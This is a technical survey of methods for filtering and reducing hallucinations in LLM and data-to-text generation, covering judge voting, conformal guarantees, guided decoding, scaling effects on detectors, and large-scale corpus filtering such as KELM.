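A majority vote among several judges helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that 45 percent of the texts are right, and that each judge passes 90 percent of the right texts and 20 percent of the wrong ones. With a single judge, 79 percent of accepted texts are right. With a majority vote among three judges who err independently, the share rises to 88 percent. Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong texts are especially convincing, and that each judge passes these 80 percent of the time and always rejects the other wrong texts. A single judge still passes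 20 percent of wrong texts, but the majority passes 22 percent, and the share of accepted texts that are right falls to 78 percent.

Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies the pass rate of wrong texts by a larger factor than that of right texts. Real LLM judges met this condition on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges, but not on the science questions of GPQA. Because the best policy varies so much, Iyengar estimates the success and pass rates from a small labelled sample and then chooses the number of attempts and judge calls. This method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on tasks in mathematics, science and programming, whereas every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

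### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to the separate claims in a text:

1. Collect n texts from the generator and split each into claims.
2. Have people label every claim as right or wrong, and have a filter score every claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more reliable.
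3. For each text, find r, the lowest threshold at which only right claims remain.
4. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest. Take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of texts with an error.
5. In each new text, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

With 99 labelled texts and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new text also has a value of r, but it is unknown. If the new text comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its r is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 values. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that its r is no higher than the 90th of the labelled values, in which case the threshold removes every wrong claim. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 labelled texts.

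The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the filter. If a poor filter gives wrong claims high scores, the values of r rise, and the threshold deletes many correct claims along with the wrong ones. An empty text counts as correct, so the method can always meet the guarantee by deleting everything. In data-to-text generation, deleting a misstated fact also leaves that fact out of the text, and the guarantee doesn't cover omissions.

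Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three collections. They scored each claim mainly by how many of five further samples repeated it. The share of biographies with no false claim rose from about a quarter to 80 percent, and the method kept roughly half of the claims. For answers to search questions, raising that share by about 15 percentage points meant removing a quarter of the claims. A similar gain on mathematics problems meant removing only a tenth.

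The promised rate is an average over possible sets of labelled texts, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher or lower. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 texts in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits. Larger samples would reduce this variation, but they would not help if the generator or the type of data changed after calibration.

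### When an average guarantee fails a group

The guarantee also averages over inputs. If one input in ten is hard, a system can meet a 90 percent guarantee while producing correct texts for 95 percent of easy inputs but only 45 percent of hard ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that even after conformal filtering, biographies were substantially less likely to be correct if their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data.

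No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without strong assumptions about the data. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) therefore requires the promised rate to hold within each of several groups, such as topics or types of user. The simplest approach is to run the procedure separately on each group's labelled texts. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a threshold that varies with features of the prompt, which also works for overlapping groups.

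Varying the threshold can help the worst-served group considerably without fully solving the problem. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) tests a related method, which returns sets of sampled answers, on trivia questions. The target success rate was 95 percent, but a single threshold achieved only 80 percent in the worst group. Conditional thresholds raised this to about 88 percent.

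For data-to-text generation, the groups could be kinds of input that generators are known to handle poorly, such as those with many triples or blank fields. The operator has to define these groups before calibration and label enough texts in each one, and any group left undefined gets no protection.

Protecting hard inputs usually means deleting more of their text. In an example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering with a 90 percent guarantee removed nearly all of the answer, while a 63 percent guarantee kept almost all of it. They propose varying the guarantee so that most of each answer survives, and reporting the resulting probability to the reader. On medical questions, this method kept at least 70 percent of the claims in most answers, with reported probabilities between 50 and 85 percent that matched the actual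 rates well. Better scores also preserve more text. At a fixed 90 percent guarantee, a learned combination of four scores kept 39 percent of claims on average, compared with 24 percent for a score based on repeated sampling alone.

### Steering the generator word by word

A filter that waits for the finished text can't stop the generator from starting a sentence that the data can't complete. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, check the text at every word instead. A classifier called the critic estimates the probability that the text so far, including a candidate for the next word, matches the data. The system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

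ln P(word) + λ ln P(match)

where λ sets the critic's influence. Suppose that after "Arthur Morry died in Brisbane", the generator gives a probability of 0.6 to adding his age and 0.4 to ending the sentence. If the critic puts the probability of a match at 0.1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second, then with λ = 0.25 the two options score −1.09 and −0.94, and the sentence ends.

The critic learns from the beginnings of human-written texts and, in the simplest version, from wrong examples made by replacing the last word of those beginnings at random. Five experts checked texts that a fine-tuned BART generated from 100 WebNLG inputs. The critic reduced the share of texts with major hallucinations from 40 to 30 percent, and the share with omissions from 25 to 20 percent. The sample is too small to show exactly how large the improvement is. The critic was 97 percent accurate on artificial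 errors, so its modest effect may be another sign that real errors are harder to recognise than artificial ones.

The critic also scores text on the assumption that the rest will be correct, so it may pass "Neff Maiava was an" even though nothing in the data can correctly complete the sentence. In TWEAK, a method from *Think While You Write* (Qiu, Embar and colleagues, 2023), the generator drafts the rest of the text for each candidate word, and a checker scores how well the data supports both the text so far and the draft. The draft counts for more at the beginning, when there is little text to judge. If the draft continues "was an" with "Albanian actor", the candidate's score drops before the generator chooses the next word.

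Qiu and colleagues tried two checkers, a general entailment model and a model they trained on WebNLG texts with altered facts. The table gives results for T5-large. The faithfulness score is an automatic measure called FactKB, and higher is better. "Before" means ordinary beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step.

| Test data and checker | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
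|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, trained checker | 31.3 | 33.3 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| GenWiki, trained checker | 14.7 | 17.5 | 37.3 | 30.6 |
| GenWiki, entailment model | 14.7 | 29.6 | 37.3 | 11.5 |

The entailment model doubled the faithfulness score on GenWiki, but BLEU fell by more than two-thirds. Some of that fall may be harmless, because GenWiki's reference texts contain so much unsupported material that more faithful texts resemble them less. But people also noticed a loss of quality on WebNLG. In side-by-side comparisons for 127 inputs, excluding ties, they preferred the trained checker's texts for faithfulness 59 percent of the time but for readability only 46 percent. The faithfulness result is weak evidence of improvement, because 59 percent is close to an even split and excluding ties shrinks an already small sample.

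The method in *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) explores a tree of possible continuations before choosing each word. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, extends it by a word and scores the result with a hallucination detector. It then chooses the next word whose branch it has visited most. The detector's training labels mark words before the first hallucinated one as supported, and that word and all later ones as unsupported. This avoids penalizing the harmless words before an error and steers the search away from branches that already contain one.

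Choi and colleagues tested KCTS on conversations based on a passage of text and on news summaries, but not on tables or graphs. In the conversations, it raised an automatic groundedness score from 76 to 92 out of 100 but lowered a naturalness score from 72 to 62. Human ratings of groundedness, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.95 to 2.37, still below ChatGPT's 2.62. Two of the three raters had co-written the paper. Steering only the first five tokens (words or parts of words) raised the automatic groundedness score to 86, which fits the idea that early mistakes lead to later ones.

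All three methods need the generator's word probabilities, so they don't work with a service that returns only finished text. They also slow generation down. KCTS, for instance, performs a search for each word and runs the generator and the detector once at every step of that search. Steered text still needs a final check by a different filter, because steering has already removed most of the errors its own classifier can detect.

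### Correcting a text from the filter's report

A filter that lists each mismatch can guide a correction. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gave XQDT's list of omitted, changed and added facts to a second language model, which revised the text. XQDT then checked the new version, and the process ran for up to three rounds. The researchers compared this method with self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises the text without an outside verifier. The original texts came from Control Prefix, a strong generator for WebNLG. The table shows the results when Llama 3.1 8B made the revisions. PARENT is similar to BLEU but also rewards agreement with the source data.

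| Feedback | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 53.8 | 65.6 |
| Self-refinement, three rounds | 47.3 | 62.7 |
| Entailment filter, three rounds | 53.1 | 65.2 |
| XQDT, one round | 53.9 | 65.7 |
| XQDT, three rounds | 53.9 | 65.7 |

Self-refinement made the texts worse, and XQDT's feedback made almost no difference. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues point out that the original texts were already good, which left little to correct. Their measures also don't count false statements, so correcting one wrong date would barely change the scores. The experiment is good evidence against unguided self-refinement with this model, but it can't show how many errors XQDT's feedback removed.

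Feedback from XQDT helped much more in the opposite task, extracting triples from text, where it raised the F1 for exactly correct triples by up to 9.9 percentage points on GenWiki and 6.6 on WebNLG. A triple is easy to add, delete or replace, but a correction to a text has to fit into a sentence without changing the facts around it.

False alarms are more dangerous in correction than in refusal, because a model that acts on one may spoil a correct statement. With a base rate of 1 percent, the filter from the first example flags 8 wrong statements and 99 correct ones. If the reviser fixes all 8 but introduces an error into a tenth of the correct ones, the text ends up with about two more errors than it had before. At a base rate of 10 percent, the same reviser would fix 80 errors and introduce 9. Correction therefore reduces errors only if

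flag precision × share of errors fixed > (1 − flag precision) × share of correct statements spoiled

Limiting the edits a reviser can make would reduce the damage it does. If the text adds a fact that isn't in the source data, the reviser only needs to delete it. If the text changes a fact, a program can often substitute the correct value from the source data without having a language model rewrite the sentence.

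### Falling back on a template

When a text fails the filter, the system can release a templated sentence instead, such as "The birth place of Marie Curie is Warsaw." In the earlier example, the system released 830 texts with 20 errors when it refused all flagged texts. If it used templates for the other 170 inputs and all the templated texts were correct, every input would have a text and the error rate would be 2.0 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for unlimited retrying. Retrying once before using a template would result in 27 errors but only 40 templated texts. Using templates without retrying produces fewer errors than unlimited retrying as long as less than 7 percent of the templated texts are wrong.

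The rule-based program that GPT-4.1 agents wrote for WebNLG met that standard. But the inputs that reach the fallback are harder than average, and some of the difficulties affect templates too. For example, "The godparent of Anna is Maria" is wrong if the database lists the two people in the opposite order. A template also can't state a total or a comparison unless someone has written code to calculate it. Unlike generated text, each template needs human approval only once.

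A less drastic option is to keep the language model but give it a fixed plan. *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system in which Flan-T5 orders and groups the triples before GPT-4 or Mistral turns them into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave it 5.62 for adding nothing, slightly above the 5.52 that the paper reports as the average for language models. It scored 5.33 for leaving nothing out, slightly below the average of 5.41. An inspection of the plans showed that some omissions occurred because Flan-T5 had dropped triples before the writing began. A program that fills one template per triple avoids this problem, but its prose is stiffer.

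## Larger generators and larger filters

Larger generators make fewer mistakes, but filters seem to catch a smaller share of the ones that remain. The most tightly controlled experiment can't confirm this, because it used a measure that falls automatically as errors become rarer. Newer studies with better measures mostly suggest the same pattern. Enlarging the filter helps less than one might expect, and sometimes not at all.

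### Models trained only on triples

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained language models from scratch using only triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. This is rarely possible with a model trained on web text. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from about 6.5 million triples to more than 550 million.

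To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and had it generate the object. They counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects the data gives for that subject and relation. If the data gives Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, "Krakow" is a hallucination. If the data lists twelve tracks for an album, any of the twelve is correct.

The models were given no source data, so this tests memory rather than data-to-text generation. It resembles what happens when a generator has started on a detail that is missing from its input and must complete it from its training.

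For a fixed training set, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less. On the smallest training set, the best model still made errors on about 5 percent of the facts it had seen. On facts held back from training, no model had an error rate below 50 percent, because birth dates and track names can't be worked out from other facts.

Models of the same size, trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), hallucinated more when the dataset had ten times as many triples. They had more separate facts to memorise, and each fact appeared only once per epoch. Hron and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker with ordinary training text because it repeats many facts.

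The models needed at least 20 epochs to approach their lowest error rate on seen facts, while developers usually train for one or a few. The extra epochs eventually raised the error rate on unseen facts. Reaching a 5 percent error rate on seen facts also took models about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for that much training data.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, reduced the error rate on seen facts from about 5 to 1.5 percent. But where several objects were correct, such as a paper's authors, the model named fewer of them, so part of the improvement came from making fewer distinct claims.

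### Four kinds of detector

Hron and colleagues then trained filters, which they call detectors, to recognise the wrong completions. They varied two things:

- The detector judged either the whole triple once it was complete, or each token of the object in turn, looking for the first wrong one.
- Training changed either a new output layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen as in a probe, or all the network's weights.

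In all four set-ups, the detector started as a copy of the generator whose completions it checked, so a larger generator always had a larger detector.

Training all the weights worked better than training the output layer alone. Detectors were also more accurate on larger generators, but this is weak evidence that they were better at finding errors, because a detector that flags nothing is 95 percent accurate if only 5 percent of completions are wrong.

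Hron and colleagues therefore relied on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), the average flag precision over all catch rates from 0 to 100 percent. Detectors scored highest on this measure when they judged whole triples. They scored lower when their generator made fewer mistakes, and the largest, longest-trained generators made the fewest. The researchers concluded that as a model grows, its remaining hallucinations become harder to detect.

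### How much the base rate could explain

AUC-PR depends on the share of hallucinations in the test data, though they chose it believing that it doesn't. A filter with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent has a flag precision of 89 percent when half of the outputs are wrong, but only 30 percent when 5 percent are wrong. A filter that assigns scores at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of hallucinations.

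This effect is big enough to produce the whole trend. Suppose a filter's scores for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.90. With the same filter and the same kind of errors, its AUC-PR is about 0.90 when half of the outputs are wrong and about 0.46 when 5 percent are. The base rate of errors also affects the full precision-recall curves. These are highest for the smallest generators and lowest for the largest, which is the order that the base rates alone would produce.

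*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports both the AUC-PR of a filter that looks for inconsistencies about key facts and the share of answers that were wrong. On the smallest Phi-3 model's answers to three sets of questions, the filter's AUC-PR was 0.69, 0.74 and 0.63. Random scores would have given 0.65, 0.69 and 0.49, because 65, 69 and 49 percent of the answers were wrong. The filter's improvement over random scores was largest on the third set, where its AUC-PR was lowest.

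Hron and colleagues concede that the imbalance between right and wrong outputs strongly affected their detectors, and that they did not try to correct for it. Imbalance also affects training. A detector for a generator that errs 5 percent of the time is trained on a tenth as many errors per thousand examples as one for a generator that errs half the time. It may therefore actually be a worse detector, even if the errors are no subtler.

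The existing outputs would allow a fairer test. Neither AUROC nor the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate changes with the base rate, so if either fell as generators grew, the base rate of the test data could not be the reason. Training each detector on equal numbers of right and wrong examples would rule out the base rate's effect on training as well. Running one detector on every generator's outputs would also help, since here the detectors grew along with the generators.

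### Catch rates for weak and strong generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured catch rates directly. They had 15 language models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, solve problems and judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. To compare generators fairly, they calculated catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

Errors by stronger generators were much harder to catch. When judging math solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly all judges, and for questions of knowledge and reasoning. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to see, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

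The judges also accepted more of the strong generators' correct solutions, so they may have become more lenient towards well-written work. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold of a filter that catches 68 percent of errors with a 10 percent false alarm rate could cut its catch rate to 17 percent and its false alarm rate to below 1 percent. Yes/no verdicts are not enough to fully separate the effects of leniency and subtler errors. Either way, an operator who acts on the verdicts misses the same errors.

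A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but this helps less if the filter also catches a smaller share of them. If a weak generator is wrong 30 percent of the time and a filter catches 68 percent of its errors, 96 wrong outputs in 1,000 get through. If a strong generator is wrong 10 percent of the time and the filter catches 17 percent of its errors, 83 get through. Filtering shrinks the strong generator's advantage from 200 fewer wrong outputs to 13. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on moderately easy mathematics problems, where Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B, but only 2.5 points more often after GPT-4o had filtered both.

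A judge of mathematics has to work out the answer, whereas a data-to-text filter can check against the source data. That should make changed facts easy to catch however strong the generator is, but it helps less with added claims. The human check by Priyanka and colleagues fits this. Their judges caught most of the unfaithful texts from T5-large but almost none of those from the much larger Nemotron, all of which contained added claims. One generator was fine-tuned and the other prompted, so the difference may not be due to size.

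The RAGTruth results are less clear. The combined filter that Rathmayr and colleagues tested did worse on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on most of the open models, but it did about as badly on Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the Llama models.

Models of similar size can also differ in how detectable their errors are. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) put each trivia question three times to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as repeated if at least two of the three samples agreed on it. Repeated errors made up 59 to 77 percent of errors for three of the models but 16 to 30 percent for the fourth, Dream. Filters that compare samples were worse at catching repeated errors in all twelve combinations of model and test. An operator who switches generators may therefore need to retest a sampling filter, even if the new generator has the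 same error rate.

### Mistakes that generators and judges share

A judge might miss a strong generator's errors because it would make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

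Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are, because both would give the right answer and be marked wrong.

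When one model's answers were used as the key for judging other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared, and underrated more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves.

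Using several judges is a partial remedy at best. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. Averaging ten such judges reduces noise only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r). The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

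A different model family does not guarantee independence either. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure in which some models quote evidence for and against a claim and an auditor model checks each quotation. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma one of similar size changed the share of issued verdicts that were correct from 79 to 77 percent, and did not make the verdicts more independent of a separate Qwen judge.

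Most of these studies concern answers from memory. A judge that is given the source data can detect that "Krakow" is the wrong birthplace for Marie Curie by comparing it with the data. Associations shared by the generator and the judge matter more when the text adds claims that aren't in the data. If both associate "largest city" with "county seat", the judge may be less likely to flag the error when the generator adds one because the data contains the other. No one has measured how often this happens in data-to-text generation.

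### Error rates of recent generators

Recent models still add to and alter the information in their sources, at rates that depend heavily on the test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given human-labelled examples of hallucinations and ranks models on summaries, question answering and data-to-text generation. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents a selection of its results.

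| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

Size explains little of this ranking. Mistral Small does better than a Qwen model three times as large, and Google's Flash model matches the larger Pro. All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, has introduced a harder set of articles to summarise, designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its older and newer rates aren't comparable.

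Generator size matters more when the models compared span a wider range of sizes. Kochelka and colleagues had nine open models turn sets of one to nine triples into text in four languages. The judge, Kimi K3, found unsupported information in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of texts from models with more than 100 billion parameters, 1.3 to 2.4 percent from medium-sized ones and 3.6 to 12.8 percent from the smallest. Within each group, the rate depended on whether the generator treated the input as factual, altered or invented. The smallest models did especially badly in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. In English, their average faithfulness score was 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the largest.

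These rates are probably too low, because Kimi K3 scored the same texts between 0.16 and 0.35 points higher than people did. The error may also differ between generators. If judges miss more of a strong generator's mistakes, as they did with Nemotron's, an automatic ranking exaggerates that generator's lead.

### Larger versions of the same filter

Hron and colleagues report in their abstract that larger detectors perform better on a given generator's outputs. This result comes from comparing a detector in which all of the network's weights were trained with one in which only the output layer was trained. Both detectors contain the same network, and the "larger" one has more trainable weights. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that a filter built on a 14-billion-parameter model will outperform one built on a 3-billion-parameter model.

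Efimov-Zhang and colleagues made the second kind of comparison with XQDT, their verifier that lists each mismatch between data and text. The table compares five sizes of Qwen3, all fine-tuned on the same artificial WebNLG errors.

| Parameters | F1, artificial errors of all kinds | F1, artificial additions | Correlation with human F1 ratings | F1, errors in KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87% | 70% | 0.78 | 45% |
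| 1.7 billion | 89% | 74% | 0.73 | – |
| 4 billion | 90% | 78% | 0.88 | 58% |
| 8 billion | 91% | 79% | 0.90 | 69% |
| 14 billion | 92% | 81% | 0.70 | 48% |

On artificial errors, a model 23 times larger scored less than five points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from additions, because the smallest version already scored 95 to 96 percent on omissions and changed facts.

The advantage disappeared on real texts. The 14-billion-parameter version agreed with people less than the smallest one did, and Gemma 3 showed the same reversal, with a correlation of 0.87 at 4 billion parameters and 0.63 at 12 billion. Size also made little difference to XQDT's poor results on real E2E additions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest models learn patterns peculiar to the artificial errors, which would explain why their scores keep rising only on those errors. However, each size was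 trained only once, so some of the ups and downs may be due to chance variation in training.

Probes also gain little from a larger observer. Going from a 3- to a 14-billion-parameter observer raised the AUROC of Rathmayr and colleagues' probe by only 0.015. But the probe itself stayed the same size, because its input is compressed to 512 numbers whatever the size of the observer. Without that compression, AUROC fell from 0.851 with the 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.810 with 7 billion and 0.801 with 14 billion, because a probe with more weights memorises more of its training set.

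The amount of labelled data probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Hron and colleagues. They labelled completions automatically by looking them up in the graph, which gave them well over a million examples for each detector. Training every weight is worthwhile with that many examples, but may not be with the 15,090 labelled responses available for the probe.

Among small filters, larger models do perform better. LettuceDetect, the word-by-word classifier, has an AUROC of 0.840 with 150 million parameters and 0.864 with 396 million. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) reports that RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, beat the 125-million-parameter version by 12 to 15 percentage points and scored between fine-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o outperformed all of them without fine-tuning, but at a much higher cost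 per text. On one of the two tests, it scored 95.5 percent and RoBERTa-large scored 90.2.

### Larger prompted judges

Results for prompted judges are less consistent. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, AUROC rose with size from 0.661 to 0.728. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) found that the effect of size differed between model families, and that much smaller entailment models also performed well.

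*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented citations, included four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and no search tools. All four performed close to chance. The smallest flagged 96 percent of the citations as invented and the 14-billion-parameter model 98.5 percent, with a typical stated confidence of 0.95. The models had no source to check against and could use only what they had memorized, which wasn't reliable enough even in the larger models.

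A larger judge can also look worse because it is stricter. Pavlíček and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 models the same evidence for 300 claims. The 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 and the 27-billion-parameter model on 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times and the smaller one 93 times. If used as a filter that passes only claims it judges supported, the larger model would have blocked 61 of the 105 supported claims, and the smaller one 33. On the 45 claims that the evidence couldn't settle, the larger model recognised the lack of evidence 38 times and the smaller one 33. A fair comparison would require setting both models to the same false alarm rate, which isn't possible with single verdicts.

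The choice of model can matter more than its reasoning effort. Kochelka and colleagues compared models' faithfulness scores with human scores on 108 texts held back for testing, using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 and Kimi K3 0.71, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored 0.35, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.75 with low reasoning effort and 0.74 with high.

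Using a stronger model as the filter helps least when the generator is also strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators improved, because both filters missed more errors. With strong generators, neither filter raised the share of correct answers by more than about ten percentage points, even on the problems where filtering helped most.

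## Filtering text in large volumes

A filter's catch rate and false alarm rate don't depend on how many texts it checks, but the number of mistakes it makes does. People can review every flag in a few thousand texts but not in millions, so at that scale the operator has to estimate from samples how many errors remain and how much correct text the filter has removed.

Suppose a system writes 18 million statements, 5 percent of them false, and the filter blocks 80 percent of the false statements and 10 percent of the true ones.

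| | Wrong statements | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900,000 | 17,100,000 |
| Blocked | 720,000 | 1,710,000 |
| Released | 180,000 | 15,390,000 |

The filter lowers the error rate from 5 to 1.2 percent, but 180,000 errors remain, and it blocks more than two correct statements for every wrong one. Catching 90 percent of the errors would remove another 90,000. If the filter blocked only 1 percent of correct statements, 1.54 million more of them would get through.

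Errors in a large collection also repeat. A generator that misreads one relation may do so in every record that contains it, so correcting one fault can remove thousands of errors.

### KELM

Eighteen million is roughly the size of KELM, the collection on which XQDT's developers tested their verifier. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, set out to turn the whole of English Wikidata into sentences that language models could learn from or search. Wikidata then had about 6 million entities and 45 million triples. The work had five steps:

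1. Match triples to sentences in the opening section of the subject's Wikipedia article. This produced the TekGen training collection, with about 8 million examples covering 663 of Wikidata's 1,522 relations.
2. Fine-tune T5-large on these examples for 5,000 steps, then on WebNLG for 500.
3. Divide the triples about each entity into sets of up to five, putting together relations that often share a sentence.
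4. Generate a text for each set.
5. Score every text with a filter and delete the lowest-scoring 1 percent.

The WebNLG stage was meant to reduce hallucination. After the first stage alone, the model's output wrongly described Neff Maiava as an Albanian actor. One annotator rated texts from a model without the WebNLG stage at an average of 2.73 for meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The full system scored 4.36 with two raters per text, and a T5 trained on WebNLG alone scored 3.97.

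The filter was a small BERT model that took the triples and the text and returned a score from 0 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on people's ratings of system outputs from the 2017 WebNLG competition, plus human-written texts that counted as perfect. They had only 2,706 examples and kept a tenth of them for testing. On those, the filter's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings.

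Deleting 1 percent of the texts removed about 180,000 of them. If 5 percent of the texts were wrong, this could have caught at most a fifth of the errors. Such a lenient threshold keeps nearly all of Wikidata in the collection, but the collection's accuracy then depends mostly on the generator making few errors.

In 2026, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested how well a verifier could find the errors that remain in KELM. They chose 60 pairs of data and text, ten for each graph size from one to six triples. They favoured rare relations and a wide spread of estimated quality, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of KELM is wrong. The 8-billion-parameter XQDT correctly judged whether the text fully matched the data in 47 of the 60 pairs.

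For individual errors, XQDT's precision was 69 percent and its recall 74 percent, while a prompted GPT-5.1 had a precision of 64 percent and a recall of 87 percent. GPT-5.1 may be better for making a list that people will check, and XQDT for deleting texts automatically, though with 60 pairs neither advantage is certain. XQDT did worse on larger graphs, with an F1 of at least 80 percent for one or two triples and below 60 percent for five or six.

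### Discarding half of the output

A filter can be much stricter when the collection doesn't have to cover particular facts. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to write commonsense knowledge as triples. One triple links the event "X learns to type fast" to something X needed first, "to have taken typing lessons". There was no source data, so the filter, which they called a critic, had to judge whether a triple was plausible rather than faithful to a source.

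GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events and ten continuations of each event for each of seven relations. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.5 million triples. People judged 10,000 of them, and West and colleagues used these judgments to train and test the critic, a RoBERTa-large classifier. They then tried several thresholds for the critic and had people rate samples of the triples that passed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, with every triple that people didn't accept counted as wrong.

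| Triples kept | Accepted by people | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | – | – |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 58% | 12% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 73% | 21% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 90% | 44% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 94% | 53% |

A comparable human-written collection had 0.6 million triples, of which people accepted 86.8 percent, so even the most lenient threshold produced a larger and slightly more accurate collection. Each further tightening of the threshold sacrificed more good triples. Cutting the collection from 3.0 to 2.5 million triples removed about 50,000 bad ones and 450,000 good ones.

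Discarding triples did no visible harm to a model trained on the rest. When West and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered triples, people accepted 78.4 percent of its output. When they used only the triples that passed the strictest filter, people accepted 87.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent of GPT-3's own output. One good triple about typing can replace another in training data, but a data-to-text system can't replace a blocked text about one company with a text about a different one.

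The method spread, and *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as a general way to extract knowledge from language models: generating text in bulk, training a critic, and keeping only the text the critic accepts.

### Human review and sampling audits

West and colleagues paid 17 cents per task and estimated that each took 30 seconds. At that rate, having one person check each of the 2.43 million blocked statements in the opening example would take about 20,000 hours and cost $413,000. Comparing a text with several triples would take longer. The review would recover correct statements but would not find any of the 180,000 errors already released.

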